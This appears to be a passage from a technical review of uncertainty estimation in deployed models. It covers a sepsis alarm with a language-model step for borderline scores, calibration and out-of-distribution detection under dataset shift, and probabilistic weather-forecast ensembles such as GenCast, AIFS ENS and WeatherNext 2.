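San Diego's two emergency departments began using COMPOSER's alerts in December 2022. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared 1,152 septic patients from the first five months with 5,065 from the two years before. Nurses received an average of only 1.65 alerts each per month, and in more than half the cases they responded that they would notify a doctor immediately.

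In those five months, 9.5% of the septic patients died in hospital. A statistical model based on the earlier period predicted 11.4%, with a 95% interval from 9.8% to 13.0%. The difference is about 22 deaths. Patients also received the full set of recommended treatments more often, in 53.4% of cases against a predicted 48.4%.

The result depends heavily on the prediction. The death rate before COMPOSER was 10.3%, so the observed fall was 0.8 percentage points, which could easily be chance in a group of 1,152. The other 1.1 points come from the statistical model's estimate that the death rate would otherwise have risen. The model adjusted for factors such as how ill the patients were, and its estimate may be right, but nobody can observe what would have happened without COMPOSER.

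Boussina and colleagues did not randomise patients, and both departments switched at the same time, so there was no comparison group during those months. The death rate fell significantly at one hospital but not at the other. Any new alert may also make staff think about sepsis more often for a while. The study did not examine harm to patients without sepsis, such as unnecessary antibiotics.

Even if COMPOSER saved those 22 lives, the study cannot show that the "indeterminate" label contributed. It compared a period with the alarm to a period without it, and an alarm that scored every patient might have saved as many.

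### Sending borderline scores to a language model

The next version of COMPOSER deals with a different kind of uncertainty. A patient may be familiar to the system but still score close to the alarm threshold, because the measurements fit sepsis and several other illnesses about equally well. Doctors' notes often contain information that the measurements lack, such as a cough, a painful wound or the result of a scan. In *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025) added a language model that reads these notes when the score is borderline.

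A score of at least 0.75 still triggers an alarm directly, and a score below 0.5 does not. For scores in between, the language model searches the notes for signs of sepsis and of illnesses that resemble it. A separate calculator then ranks the possible diagnoses. The alarm sounds only if severe sepsis is among the top five and the language model finds that the notes suggest a bacterial infection.

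On past patients, this raised precision from 22.6% to 52.9%, while the share of septic patients caught barely changed, from 72.9% to 72.1%. On 754 new emergency visits in May and June 2024, the share caught stayed at 70.8% and precision rose from 25.1% to 58.2%, so false alarms fell from about three in four alarms to about two in five. When the language model had to identify sepsis from the notes alone, it caught only 34.4% of cases.

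Some of the remaining false alarms were useful. Two clinicians reviewed 50 of them and agreed that in 31 there had been reason to suspect a bacterial infection when the alarm sounded. But a note may suggest infection because the doctor who wrote it already suspects one. The alarm may then add little for that patient, and precision does not measure this.

This comparison is better evidence for acting on uncertainty than the one with the ordinary network, because both versions use the same COMPOSER scores. The added step consults a second source of information only when the first is inconclusive, as the clinic does when it refers patients in the middle band to a specialist. It does not help when a patient's record looks familiar but is misleading. If a new virus pushed the score to 0.9, the alarm would sound without any person or software checking the notes.

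According to *COMPOSER-LLM*, an article by the system's developers, the 2024 test ran silently, so it measured the alarms' accuracy but not their effect on patients. *Integrating a Large Language Model Into Sepsis Predictive Tool Improves Clinical Acceptance*, a conference abstract from May 2026, reports that emergency staff accepted the new version more readily and that it did not delay antibiotics.

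### Randomised trials of sepsis software

Randomised trials suggest that the response to an alert can matter as much as the model behind it. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 review, describes a trial with 598 septic patients in which an alert also went to a pharmacist. The median time to antibiotics fell from 3.0 hours to 2.3, and the median time patients spent alive and out of hospital over the next 28 days rose from 22.5 days to 24.1. This appears to be the trial of Epic's first model that Boussina and colleagues mention. If so, a model that ranked patients poorly at Michigan could still help when a hospital organised a quick response. In a Thai trial in the same review, a machine learning alert raised the share of patients treated within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%.

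A newer trial in San Diego tested a language model that helps physicians treat sepsis rather than detect it. Clinical Trials Arena reports that 66 emergency physicians took part, some of whom received quick feedback from the model on whether they were following the sepsis guidelines. Those who received feedback complied in 82.9% of cases, compared with 70.1% for the others. The US Food and Drug Administration has cleared a competing alarm from Johns Hopkins University, the Targeted Real-Time Early Warning System, according to HospiMedica's *FDA-Cleared AI System Detects Sepsis Earlier and Reduces Mortality* (2026).

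None of these trials compared an alarm that can withhold its score with one that always gives a score. A hospital that already runs COMPOSER could make that comparison by showing the "indeterminate" label to a random half of its nurses and recording whether their patients get the missing tests sooner.

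## Experiments on whether uncertainty estimates hold up on unfamiliar data

It is unclear whether COMPOSER would have recognised COVID-19 patients as unfamiliar, and the same doubt applies to uncertainty estimates in general. A model learns its confidence from the same examples as its predictions, so both may fail when the inputs change. The estimates would then be reliable on ordinary cases but not on unfamiliar ones, where people need them most. Researchers can test this by corrupting a trained model's inputs by a known amount and comparing its confidence with its accuracy.

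Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran the first large comparison of this kind in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* They trained classifiers on two standard collections of photographs, CIFAR-10 (ten classes) and ImageNet (1,000 classes). They then made 80 damaged versions of each test set by applying 16 types of damage, such as blur and fog, at five strengths each.

Ideally, a model's confidence would fall as fast as its accuracy when it meets unfamiliar data. A system that abstains when its confidence is low would then abstain more often in fog, even if nobody had programmed it to recognise fog.

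The table gives the calibration gap, in percentage points, for four of the methods compared. The ensemble had ten networks. A quarter of the damaged test sets had a gap larger than the upper quartile.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax | 12.7 | 28.8 | 10.2 | 16.4 |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9 | 18.0 | 7.2 | 12.9 |
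| Dropout sampling | 3.4 | 17.4 | 4.3 | 10.9 |
| Ensemble | 3.7 | 11.0 | 3.2 | 5.3 |

Accuracy and calibration got worse with every method as the damage increased. Ensembles stayed the most accurate and had the smallest calibration gaps under heavy damage. Networks with twice as many filters did no better than the originals, so the ensemble's advantage did not come simply from its size. An ensemble of five networks gave most of the benefit of an ensemble of fifty. The faster form of dropout, which samples only the last layer, had a median calibration gap of 13.6 points on CIFAR-10, slightly worse than plain softmax.

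### Why recalibration did not carry over

Temperature scaling is the usual way to correct an overconfident network. It divides the network's raw scores by a single number, T, before softmax turns them into probabilities. Engineers choose T using held-out familiar examples. For example, if the raw scores for "cat" and "dog" are 4 and 0, softmax gives "cat" a probability of 98%. If answers given 98% are right only 88% of the time, engineers can set T to 2, which reduces the scores to 2 and 0 and the probability to 88%.

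If fog cuts the accuracy of these answers to 60%, T would have to be about 10 for the model's confidence to match, but it is still 2 because the engineers chose it on clear photographs. Temperature scaling still helped on the damaged photographs, as the table shows, but the gap grew quickly as the damage increased. On records of online advertising in which Ovadia and colleagues replaced some of the category values at random, temperature scaling increased the median gap from 9.7 points to 11.3.

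Other methods beat ensembles on some tests. Dropout had the smallest median gap on the advertising records, and variational inference did best on handwritten digits but was hard to get working on larger problems. Even the best method could be badly overconfident. In a test on genetic sequences, the classifiers were trained on ten kinds of bacteria and tested on those ten plus 60 others. When the ensemble was at least 90% confident, it was right less than 65% of the time.

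### What changed with large pretrained models

The networks in that comparison were small by current standards, and developers now usually start from a model already trained on a huge collection of images. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three newer networks of this sort with three older ones. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, ConvNeXt, a newer network, was right 86.2% of the time, but its confidence was too low, giving it a calibration gap of 9.4 points. Vision Transformer, an older network, was right 81.8% of the time and had a gap of 3.8 points.

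When the researchers damaged the photographs, the newer networks became less accurate but better calibrated. Damage usually raises confidence relative to accuracy, which widens the gap between them in an overconfident model but narrows it in an underconfident one. For example, a model that is 75% confident and right 85% of the time has a gap of ten points, which disappears if fog lowers both figures to 65%.

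This improvement comes from two errors cancelling out, and recalibration can undo it. Temperature scaling cut ConvNeXt's gap on ordinary photographs from 9.4 points to 1.6. But for EVA, another newer network, it increased the gap by 1.8 points at the second-highest level of damage and 3.4 points at the highest, compared with no scaling. An engineer who checked calibration only on ordinary photographs would conclude that temperature scaling had clearly worked for both networks.

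The improvement also disappeared when Hekler and colleagues adapted the networks to photographs of skin lesions. Calibration again got worse as damage to the images increased, in both newer and older networks. The researchers conclude that the earlier robustness came from pretraining on vast numbers of similar images, which a hospital may not have.

Artificial fog may not resemble the changes that hospitals see in practice. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) used real changes instead, such as mammograms from a different scanner and tissue slides from a laboratory with a different staining method. The researchers trained 420 models on eight tasks. Models that started from large pretrained models were better calibrated than models trained from scratch, on both familiar and changed data. Ensembles of three models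 improved calibration further, so this part of the 2019 result held up.

For single models, mixing in a few photographs of unrelated textures during recalibration also improved calibration on changed data, even for medical scans. The extra images probably work by lowering confidence in general, so calibration on familiar images often got worse. With ensembles, they often made calibration worse on the changed data too.

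In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) report much worse results for satellite images. They tested 16 encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers, and trained a small classifier on top of each. On two collections of clear images, the average calibration gap was 2.3 points for encoders pretrained on satellite and aerial pictures and 2.4 for general-purpose encoders. At the third grade of simulated cloud, the gap rose to 44 points for the satellite and aerial encoders and 25 for the general-purpose ones. At the highest grade, average accuracy fell to 15%, but the models remained so confident that a system rejecting low-confidence answers would have accepted nearly all their answers.

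Pretraining on similar images did not protect these models. Cloud changed the satellite encoders' output less than that of the general-purpose encoders, but removed just as much useful information from it. The classifier therefore received input that looked nearly normal and stayed confident. Ensembles did not prevent this, perhaps because Lehmann and colleagues left the encoders unchanged, so every member of an ensemble relied on the same misleading output. A Gaussian process roughly halved the gap under severe cloud but tripled it on clear images.

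Newer methods reduce the problem but don't remove it. *TrustMix* (2026) describes a method that needs only familiar data for recalibration. On the most heavily damaged photographs, this method had the lowest calibration gap or tied for the lowest. Other methods sometimes did better on a stricter measure, which uses the probability given to the correct label.

Language models have similar trouble. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) fits confidence estimates on some groups of languages and tests them on others. Its best version had a calibration gap of 8 points, compared with 14 for the model's raw probabilities. Another version did well on familiar questions but did worse than the raw probabilities when it was fitted on one kind of mathematics problem and tested on another. *CALIBER* (2026) trains a model to estimate its confidence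 before and after reasoning. This also reduced the gap on two unfamiliar sets of questions, but the paper describes calibration on unfamiliar data as still challenging.

### Detecting inputs that have no right answer

A blurred photo of a cat still has a correct label, but if a classifier trained on insects is given a photo of a twig, every label it can choose is wrong. Out-of-distribution detection methods are meant to find such inputs and set them aside.

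A detector gives each input a score and compares it with a threshold. The simplest score is the classifier's highest softmax probability, and the detector rejects the input if this is too low. It can wrongly reject a familiar input or accept an unfamiliar one. A stricter threshold accepts fewer unfamiliar inputs but rejects more familiar ones, so reducing both errors requires a better score.

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested such scores on 14 classifiers trained on ImageNet. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, the detectors also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average. In a batch of 1,000 images with 50 unfamiliar ones, a detector like this would reject at most about 20 of the unfamiliar images and about 48 familiar ones, so most of its rejections would be mistakes.

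Boult, Cruz and colleagues had already argued in *Learning and the Unknown* (2019) that rejecting uncertain inputs cannot solve this problem, because "uncertain is not unknown" and a model can be confident about an unknown input. A classifier's confidence depends mainly on how far an input lies from the boundaries between classes, and an input can be far from both those boundaries and every training example. For instance, a network that separates cats from dogs by their pointed ears might be very confident that an aeroplane is a cat because its wings are pointed.

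*Learning and the Unknown* also argues that a "garbage" class for everything irrelevant would not be enough. It says that some algorithms have provable limits on the risk from unknown classes, but that the techniques available in 2019 were insufficient, especially for deep networks.

Li and colleagues trained a network that recognised aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, then tested it on images of dogs. The training had not required the network to distinguish dogs from cats, so its internal features for the two almost completely overlapped. A detector that measured the distance between these features and those of the training images scored an AUC of 0.537, where 0.5 is chance, and no choice of threshold could have fixed this.

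The opposite error occurs with cluttered but familiar images, such as a photograph of a desk with a monitor and a coffee mug. The classifier is rightly uncertain which label to choose, but the image comes from the same collection as its training data. When Li and colleagues tested how well images like this could be distinguished from unfamiliar ones, the AUC was only about 0.6.

They then tested the usual remedies:

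- **An extra class for unknown objects.** They trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "unknown". It recognised bottles and cans as unknown, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.
- **Training the network to be uncertain about a varied set of foreign images.** This improved detection on most tests but cut accuracy on altered versions of familiar images by more than ten percentage points.
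- **Larger models and more data.** These helped slowly. Even the largest model they tested, pretrained on images from across the internet, had features that left more than 5% error in the hardest comparison, however well a detector used them.

Li and colleagues' criticism is strongest for new kinds of object. Operators of many deployed systems also need to know whether an answer is likely to be wrong, and a confidence score is a reasonable measure of that. If a classifier correctly labels a slightly foggy photograph, there is no reason to reject the photograph, even though it differs from the training data. Li and colleagues would also often prefer a model that handles such changes to one that flags them. But a model that handles fog can still label every twig as an insect, so an operator has to test it on both changed conditions and new kinds of object.

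### Why a likely image may be unfamiliar

*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) found that generative models can fail completely at detecting unfamiliar images, even though they seem better suited to the task than classifiers. They learn how likely different images are instead of how to tell classes apart, so a detector could reject any image with a low likelihood. But models trained on CIFAR-10's photographs of animals and vehicles gave higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers, which they had never seen, than to images of the kind they were trained on. The models seemed to have learned low-level statistics of the images more than what the images showed.

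Coin tosses show how an unfamiliar result can have a high likelihood. Suppose a bent coin lands heads 60% of the time, and someone tosses it 100 times. The most likely sequence is 100 heads, which is about 11 million times as likely as any particular sequence of 60 heads and 40 tails. But there are so many sequences with roughly 60 heads that one of them almost always occurs, and nobody will ever see 100 heads. A detector that rejected only unlikely sequences would accept 100 heads. Similarly, a very plain image can have a high likelihood although it looks nothing like a typical training image.

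One response is to test whether an input is typical instead of likely. That would catch the 100 heads, but Li and colleagues point out that different definitions of "typical" can give very different results, and that the choice between them can be arbitrary.

They also identify a more basic problem. The chance that an input is foreign depends on a ratio:

likelihood among foreign inputs ÷ likelihood among familiar inputs.

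A generative model trained on familiar data supplies only the bottom half of the ratio, which is how likely a reading is among familiar data. In the paper's example, familiar readings follow a bell curve centred on 0 and foreign readings follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Readings of −2 and 2 are equally likely among familiar data. But a reading of 2 is about seven times as likely among foreign readings as among familiar ones, while a reading of −2 is about 400 times less likely. To tell these two readings apart, the detector needs a description of the foreign data, which an engineer usually doesn't have.

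This also explains why a more accurate generative model isn't necessarily a better detector. When Li and colleagues deliberately made one model fit the familiar data less well, it became better at detecting foreign images. Other scores and training methods can improve detection with generative models, according to the 2018 study, but a high likelihood by itself is poor evidence that an image is familiar.

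### Uncertainty about the probabilities themselves

Some researchers blame the form of the estimate. Someone might give a 50% probability of heads both to a coin that landed heads in half of 10,000 tosses and to a coin they know nothing about. The thesis *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) argues that a single probability distribution cannot adequately express the ignorance in the second case. It proposes second-order uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the probabilities themselves. The tested coin might get a range of 49% to 51%, and the unknown coin 0% to 100%.

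Whether the range changes a decision depends on the rule for using it. In the clinic described earlier, the losses were 100 for clearing an ill patient, 10 for treating a healthy one and 4 for a referral. If a patient's average probability of disease is 2%, a clinic that minimises its expected loss will clear the patient, even if the probability could be anywhere from 0% to 20%. A clinic that guards against the worst case would refer the patient, because the expected loss could be as high as 20 for clearing and 10 for treatment, but is only 4 for a referral. A wide range also shows when another test might be worth doing.

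Ensembles and Bayesian networks already provide a form of second-order uncertainty through disagreement between their predictions. *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models* (2025) argues that these methods require too much computation and that researchers have neglected alternatives that require less. The paper also acknowledges that it is not yet clear which alternative to choose or how to make it work at a practical scale.

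Li and colleagues' results suggest a further limit on using epistemic uncertainty to detect unfamiliar inputs. They trained a Bayesian classifier on images of aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, and it became worse at detecting images of other objects as they gave it more training data. The extra data left less doubt about how to separate the three classes, so the epistemic uncertainty shrank, even though the other objects were as unfamiliar as before. A probability range for each known class has the same weakness when the input belongs to none of them.

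Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly in *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning* that machine learning largely overlooks robustness to a "qualitatively unknown future". The title refers to the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished risks that people can put odds on from uncertainty that they can't. In 2019, a hospital could have estimated how many of its patients would have influenza the next winter, but it had no sound way to calculate the chance that a virus nobody had yet described would change the relationship between fever and sepsis that its sepsis alarm relied on.

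A hospital could still count how often it has had to withdraw a model unexpectedly, and use that figure to decide how many staff to keep ready to take over. But even a more precise probability would not help the hospital predict what the next unexpected problem will be or which patients it will affect.

### The value of an imperfect detector

A poor estimate can still be better than none. A detector might catch 40% of foreign images and wrongly reject 5% of familiar ones, which is roughly what Li and colleagues found. If accepting a foreign image has a loss of 100 and a referral has a loss of 4, each foreign image the detector catches reduces the total loss by 96. In the batch of 1,000 with 50 foreign images, these catches reduce the loss by about 1,920, while needless referrals add about 190.

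The result reverses if foreign images are rare. If one image in 1,000 is foreign, the detector saves about 38 per batch on average but spends 200. It is worth using only if more than about 0.5% of the images are foreign, so an operator needs at least a rough idea of how common they are.

The same detector is much better at monitoring a whole stream of images. On 1,000 familiar images a day, it would reject about 50, and that number would usually vary by about seven either way by chance. If foreign images rose to a tenth of the total, it would reject about 85. The operator could then be confident that something had changed, even though the detector would still miss most of the foreign images. COMPOSER's developers suggest for this reason that hospitals track the share of "indeterminate" cases.

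This kind of monitoring fails if the scores don't change, as with the dogs that looked like cats or the satellite models that stayed confident under heavy cloud. The operator of a satellite system could measure cloud cover separately and stop using the model when cover exceeds the level at which the model failed in tests. This limit doesn't depend on the model's confidence, but someone has to know in advance that clouds are a problem.

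People can detect changes nobody anticipated by checking a random sample of the system's answers. Checking as few as 20 images would almost certainly reveal a fall in accuracy from 90% to 15%. This works whatever caused the fall, but only after the system has made mistakes. That may be acceptable for a map of farmland, which someone can correct the following week, but not for a car approaching a pedestrian.

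## Weather forecasting: uncertainty carried from measurements to decisions

Within about two weeks, weather forecasters can compare every prediction with what happened, so they don't need to check a random sample. They have also used explicit uncertainty for about thirty years. A weather centre computes an ensemble, a set of several dozen slightly different forecasts for the same period. If 15 of 50 forecasts have rain in Leeds on Saturday, the estimated chance of rain is 30%.

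### Why one forecast is not enough

A forecast starts from an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) makes this estimate by combining readings from satellites, weather stations and aircraft with its own previous short-range forecast (ECMWF, *From observations to forecasts*, 2026). The estimate always contains errors, because instruments cover the atmosphere unevenly and are never exact.

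These errors grow. If a temperature error of 0.1°C doubles every two days, it reaches 3.2°C after ten days. Halving the starting error with better instruments delays this by only two days. The real growth rate varies with the weather. In some conditions, forecasts from slightly different starting points stay close together for a week, and in others they separate within two days. A single forecast does not show which case applies.

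### Why training on squared error blurs a forecast

Early machine learning models such as Google's GraphCast also produced a single forecast. Their developers trained them to minimise the average squared difference between prediction and outcome. Suppose a storm is equally likely to drop 20 mm of rain on a town or to miss it. Predicting either 20 mm or nothing gives an average squared error of 200, while predicting 10 mm gives 100. Training therefore pushes the model towards 10 mm, although that amount won't fall in either case. On a forecast map, the storm looks weaker and covers a wider area.

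Averaging is even worse for wind. If half the possible outcomes have a 10 m/s wind from the west and half have one from the east, the average is no wind. *GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez et al., 2023) found that GraphCast's wind speeds were much too low.

An ensemble made from GraphCast by perturbing its starting state was consistently overconfident, and it beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on only 27% of the quantities tested. Varying the inputs was not enough because the model smoothed away the differences between runs.

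### Four ways to build an ensemble

ECMWF's Integrated Forecasting System (IFS) is a physics-based system that solves equations for the motion of the atmosphere. It starts each forecast from a slightly different state and makes random changes to the model as it runs (Lang, Alexe and colleagues, 2024, *AIFS-CRPS*). The starting states come partly from repeating the step that combines the observations, and partly from calculating which small changes to the starting state would grow fastest.

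GenCast, from Google DeepMind, is a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators. For each 12-hour step, it refines a field of random noise into a plausible next weather map, based on the two previous maps. Thirty steps make a 15-day forecast. Different noise gives a different forecast, and each one is sharp. GenCast worked fairly well when Price and colleagues started every run from the same state, but perturbing the starting state improved the results beyond the first few steps.

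ECMWF's machine learning ensemble, AIFS ENS, adds noise inside the network. *Machine Learning Process for AIFS ENS* explains that the network learns during training to shape this noise so that the forecasts vary by the right amount. AIFS ENS needs one pass through the network per forecast step, while GenCast needs 39. ECMWF put the system into daily operation on 1 July 2025, running 51 forecasts alongside the physics-based ones (ECMWF, 2025).

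*Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's later model, WeatherNext 2, which uses four separately trained networks to represent epistemic uncertainty. To represent aleatoric uncertainty, it draws 32 random numbers at every step and uses them to shift the network's parameters. The same 32 numbers affect the whole globe, so nearby places vary together. If a run is unusually warm in Paris, it will probably be warm in Brussels too, which matters to anyone planning electricity supply for both.

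| System | Starting state | Model | Variation during the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFS ensemble | Perturbed | One set of physical equations | Random changes to the model |
| GenCast | Perturbed | One network | New noise every 12 hours |
| AIFS ENS, version 1 | Perturbed | One network | New noise every 6 hours |
| WeatherNext 2 | One best estimate | Four networks | New parameter changes every 6 hours |

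Together, these systems cover uncertainty in the inputs, the internal state and the course of the weather, but none has a separate mechanism for each. WeatherNext 2, for example, does not perturb its starting states. It can partly compensate because a network trained on imperfect starting states can learn to include their errors in the variation it generates.

### Scoring a set of forecasts

An ensemble can't be right or wrong in the way a single forecast can, so forecasters score it with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). For each possible temperature z, let F(z) be the forecast probability that the temperature will be z or lower. A perfect forecast would have F(z) equal to 0 below the actual temperature and 1 from there up. The CRPS adds up the squared difference between the two over all values of z, so a lower score is better. For an ensemble, this works out as

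CRPS = average distance from the forecasts to the outcome − ½ × average distance between forecasts,

where the second average includes the pairing of each forecast with itself.

Suppose three forecasts give 1, 3 and 5°C, and the actual temperature is 1°C. The forecasts' average distance from the actual temperature is 2. Subtracting half the average distance between forecasts, 0.89, gives a CRPS of 1.11. A single forecast of 3°C would score 2, because the CRPS of a single forecast is its absolute error, as *Improved rainfall forecasts in daily use over East Africa* (2025) notes. If the actual temperature is 3°C, the single forecast scores a perfect 0 and the ensemble scores 0.44. But if 1, 3 and 5°C are equally likely, the ensemble averages 0.89 and the single forecast 1.33. On average, no forecast can beat one that gives the true probabilities. ECMWF and Google could therefore train AIFS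 ENS and WeatherNext 2 with versions of the CRPS instead of squared error.

Forecasters also check that an ensemble's spread, measured as its standard deviation, matches the root-mean-square error of the ensemble's average over many forecasts. If the average is typically wrong by 2°C but the spread is only 1.3°C, the ratio of spread to error is 0.65 and the ensemble is overconfident. Because the check averages over many forecasts, an ensemble could pass it while being too narrow before storms and too wide on calm days.

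### Test results

Price and colleagues compared 50-member ensembles from GenCast and the IFS throughout 2019, a year excluded from GenCast's training. GenCast had a significantly better CRPS on 97.4% of 1,320 combinations of variable, height and lead time. Its ratio of spread to error was usually close to one. They scored each system against the reconstruction of the actual weather that matched its own starting data, but Alet and colleagues report that the result held in 2023 when both systems were scored against the same reference. Price and colleagues left rainfall out of their main results because they did not trust the rainfall data. *Improved rainfall forecasts in daily use over East Africa* found GenCast only marginally better than the IFS in that region.

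*AIFS ENS becomes operational* (Lang and Magnusson, 2025) compares AIFS ENS with the IFS ensemble over a year ending in March 2025. AIFS ENS forecasts were up to 25% better for conditions above the surface and also better for surface temperature. They were worse for wind near the ground and for some conditions high in the atmosphere, and they were better for rainfall only in the first half of the 15-day forecast period.

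The spread of AIFS ENS was also too large for a range of variables. Lang and Magnusson think this is because it used the IFS's starting perturbations, which ECMWF had enlarged to make the IFS more reliable. AIFS ENS makes smaller errors, so it probably needs smaller perturbations. The noise inside the network may also already represent some of the starting error, which the perturbations would then include a second time. An uncertainty estimate that suits one model can therefore be wrong for its replacement.

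Alet and colleagues compared WeatherNext 2 with GenCast on weather from 2023. They scored both models with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which measures the error of a probabilistic forecast. WeatherNext 2 had a lower CRPS on 99.9% of the combinations of weather variable, altitude and lead time, by 6.5% on average. Its forecasts of cyclone tracks three days ahead were about as accurate as GenCast's two days ahead. During development, one of WeatherNext 2's networks produced unstable forecasts, and the team had to retrain it.

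*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared Google's WeatherNext 2 and GenCast with the IFS ensemble, using land temperatures from 2022. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's CRPS was 25% better than the IFS's, and GenCast's was 17% better. But a standard statistical correction improved the IFS's score by 14%, which would have closed more than half of WeatherNext 2's lead. Google's team had also used 2022 data to choose WeatherNext 2's design, so these results may overstate its skill.

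### A grower's decision about frost

Suppose a grower can spend 10,000 to protect a crop tonight, and a frost would destroy 100,000 worth of the crop if it were unprotected. The single best forecast has a low of 1°C, which would mean no frost, but 10 of the 50 forecasts in the ensemble have lows below freezing.

If the ensemble is calibrated, the chance of frost is 20%. Leaving the crop unprotected then has an expected loss of 20% × 100,000, or 20,000, twice the 10,000 price of protection. Under the expected-cost rule, the grower should protect the crop whenever the chance of frost is above 10,000 ÷ 100,000, or 10%, that is, when more than five of the 50 forecasts have frost. Over 100 nights like this one, a grower who followed the single forecast would lose about 2 million to frost, while one who protected the crop every night would spend 1 million. Protecting the crop is the better policy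 even though it would look like a waste of money on the roughly 80 nights without frost.

A neighbour who pays the same for protection but has only 30,000 at stake should not protect the crop, because the forecast probability of frost is below the neighbour's threshold of 33%. A weather centre that issued only a frost warning would have to choose one threshold for both of them.

The grower's decision also depends on the forecast's spread. If the possible temperatures follow a bell curve around 1°C, a 20% chance of frost means a standard deviation of about 1.2°C. An ensemble with two-thirds of that spread would give a chance of about 10%, at which the grower has no reason to prefer either choice. Wessel and colleagues found that the spread of the raw IFS ensemble's short-range surface temperatures was about a third too small. Its worst misses were mostly on the warm side, however, so they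 posed a greater risk to a city preparing for heat than to a grower.

Price and colleagues measured the value of forecasts for decisions of this kind, on a scale where 0 is relying on past averages and 1 is a perfect forecast. In one example, a health service must decide whether to prepare for extreme heat the next day. Preparing costs a twentieth of what the service would lose if the heat caught it unprepared. GenCast's forecasts scored 1.9 times as high as the IFS ensemble's. This result assumes that the health service follows the rule exactly, and Price and colleagues did not observe real decisions.

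### Why weather is a favourable case

ECMWF runs AIFS ENS four times a day for the whole world and soon learns how each forecast turned out. If frost follows 15% of the forecasts that gave it a 10% chance, a few thousand forecasts will reveal the error. Forecasters can also observe the outcome whatever people do in response, since covering a crop doesn't stop the frost from arriving. In medicine, antibiotics given after a sepsis alarm may prevent the outcome that would have shown whether the alarm was right, and a clinic may never hear again from a patient it cleared.

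Forecasters also have long records. Price and colleagues trained GenCast on four decades of ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, and ECMWF's *TIGGE at 20* (2026) marks two decades of a shared archive in which researchers can compare the ensembles of different weather centres. ECMWF fills gaps in these records by using a physics-based model to estimate conditions that nobody measured. The three machine learning systems still take their starting states from such a model. ECMWF's forecasts made directly from observations are experimental.

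Fast feedback helped ECMWF when it upgraded the IFS in May 2026. The new version produced a more accurate starting state, but feeding it to the existing AIFS made the forecasts significantly worse, according to a presentation by ECMWF (2026). The networks had learned from the old starting states, including their errors, so the more accurate states were a distribution shift. ECMWF found the problem by running the old network on trial data, retrained it on examples from the new version, and switched to the new versions of both systems on the same day. By contrast, Michigan's hospital could not test its sepsis alarm on COVID-19 patients before they arrived.

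ECMWF's *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) introduces experimental machine learning forecasts up to six weeks ahead. A year contains fewer than nine separate six-week periods, so errors in these forecasts' probabilities will take much longer to find than errors in shorter-range forecasts.

### Record-breaking weather

Extreme events are rare, so feedback on them is slow even in weather forecasting. A model that learns from the past also seems most likely to fail on them. Zhang and colleagues reported in 2026 that GraphCast and two similar models underestimated how often records would be broken and by how much, and did worse than ECMWF's single physics-based forecast. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) recounts Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that such models were structurally limited in extrapolating to unprecedented conditions.

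Van Velthoven and colleagues reply that these models were trained to predict averages. Suppose tomorrow's high could be anything from 30 to 40°C, with an average of 35°C. A perfect forecast of that average will be four degrees too low if we look only at the days that reached 39°C. The more extreme the record, the larger the error, even if the model uses all the information that could possibly be available. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) applied the same statistical correction method to all the single forecasts before comparing them, and found that the machine learning models were more informative about extremes than the physics-based models in most settings.

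With an ensemble, a fairer test is whether enough of the forecasts reached the record. Wessel and colleagues counted a temperature as a record if it was higher than any at the same place, month and hour from 1979 to 2017. Between 39% and 45% of the 2022 records were hotter than every forecast in the IFS ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11% to 21% for GenCast. In London on 19 July 2022, the temperature was above all 50 IFS forecasts made 12 hours earlier, so a city that treated the share of forecasts as the probability would not have prepared, however little preparation cost.

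The statistically corrected IFS missed 9% to 16% of the records, which matched the machine learning models. This was partly because it predicted records too often, and it scored worse when false alarms were also counted. At individual weather stations, about half the records were still above every forecast from either Google model, compared with 62% to 63% for the IFS.

Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four machine learning ensembles, including WeatherNext 2 and a small version of GenCast, on a coarser grid. For record heat two days ahead, all four scored 18% to 34% better than the IFS ensemble on a version of the CRPS that counts only the range beyond the old record. Ten days ahead, they scored 2% to 10% better. For record wind two days ahead, three of the four beat the IFS, but the small GenCast was 29% worse.

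Evidence on the most extreme heat is limited, because only 28 cases in the year were more than two standard deviations beyond the old record. The machine learning ensembles scored 55% to 62% better than the IFS at that level, but mostly because the IFS predicted such heat about eight times as often as it occurred. In those 28 cases, WeatherNext 2's forecasts were 18% worse than the IFS's. Scoring only those cases favours any system that predicts extreme heat too often, but the result still means that the better overall score is not evidence of better warnings when such heat occurs.

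It is uncertain which records were broken. Wessel and colleagues checked forecasts against two ECMWF reconstructions of the 2022 weather. One contained about 796,000 record-breaking cases and the other 623,000, but only 317,000 appeared in both. Against the reconstruction they consider less reliable, the Google models lost much of their advantage, and the IFS predicted some records better.

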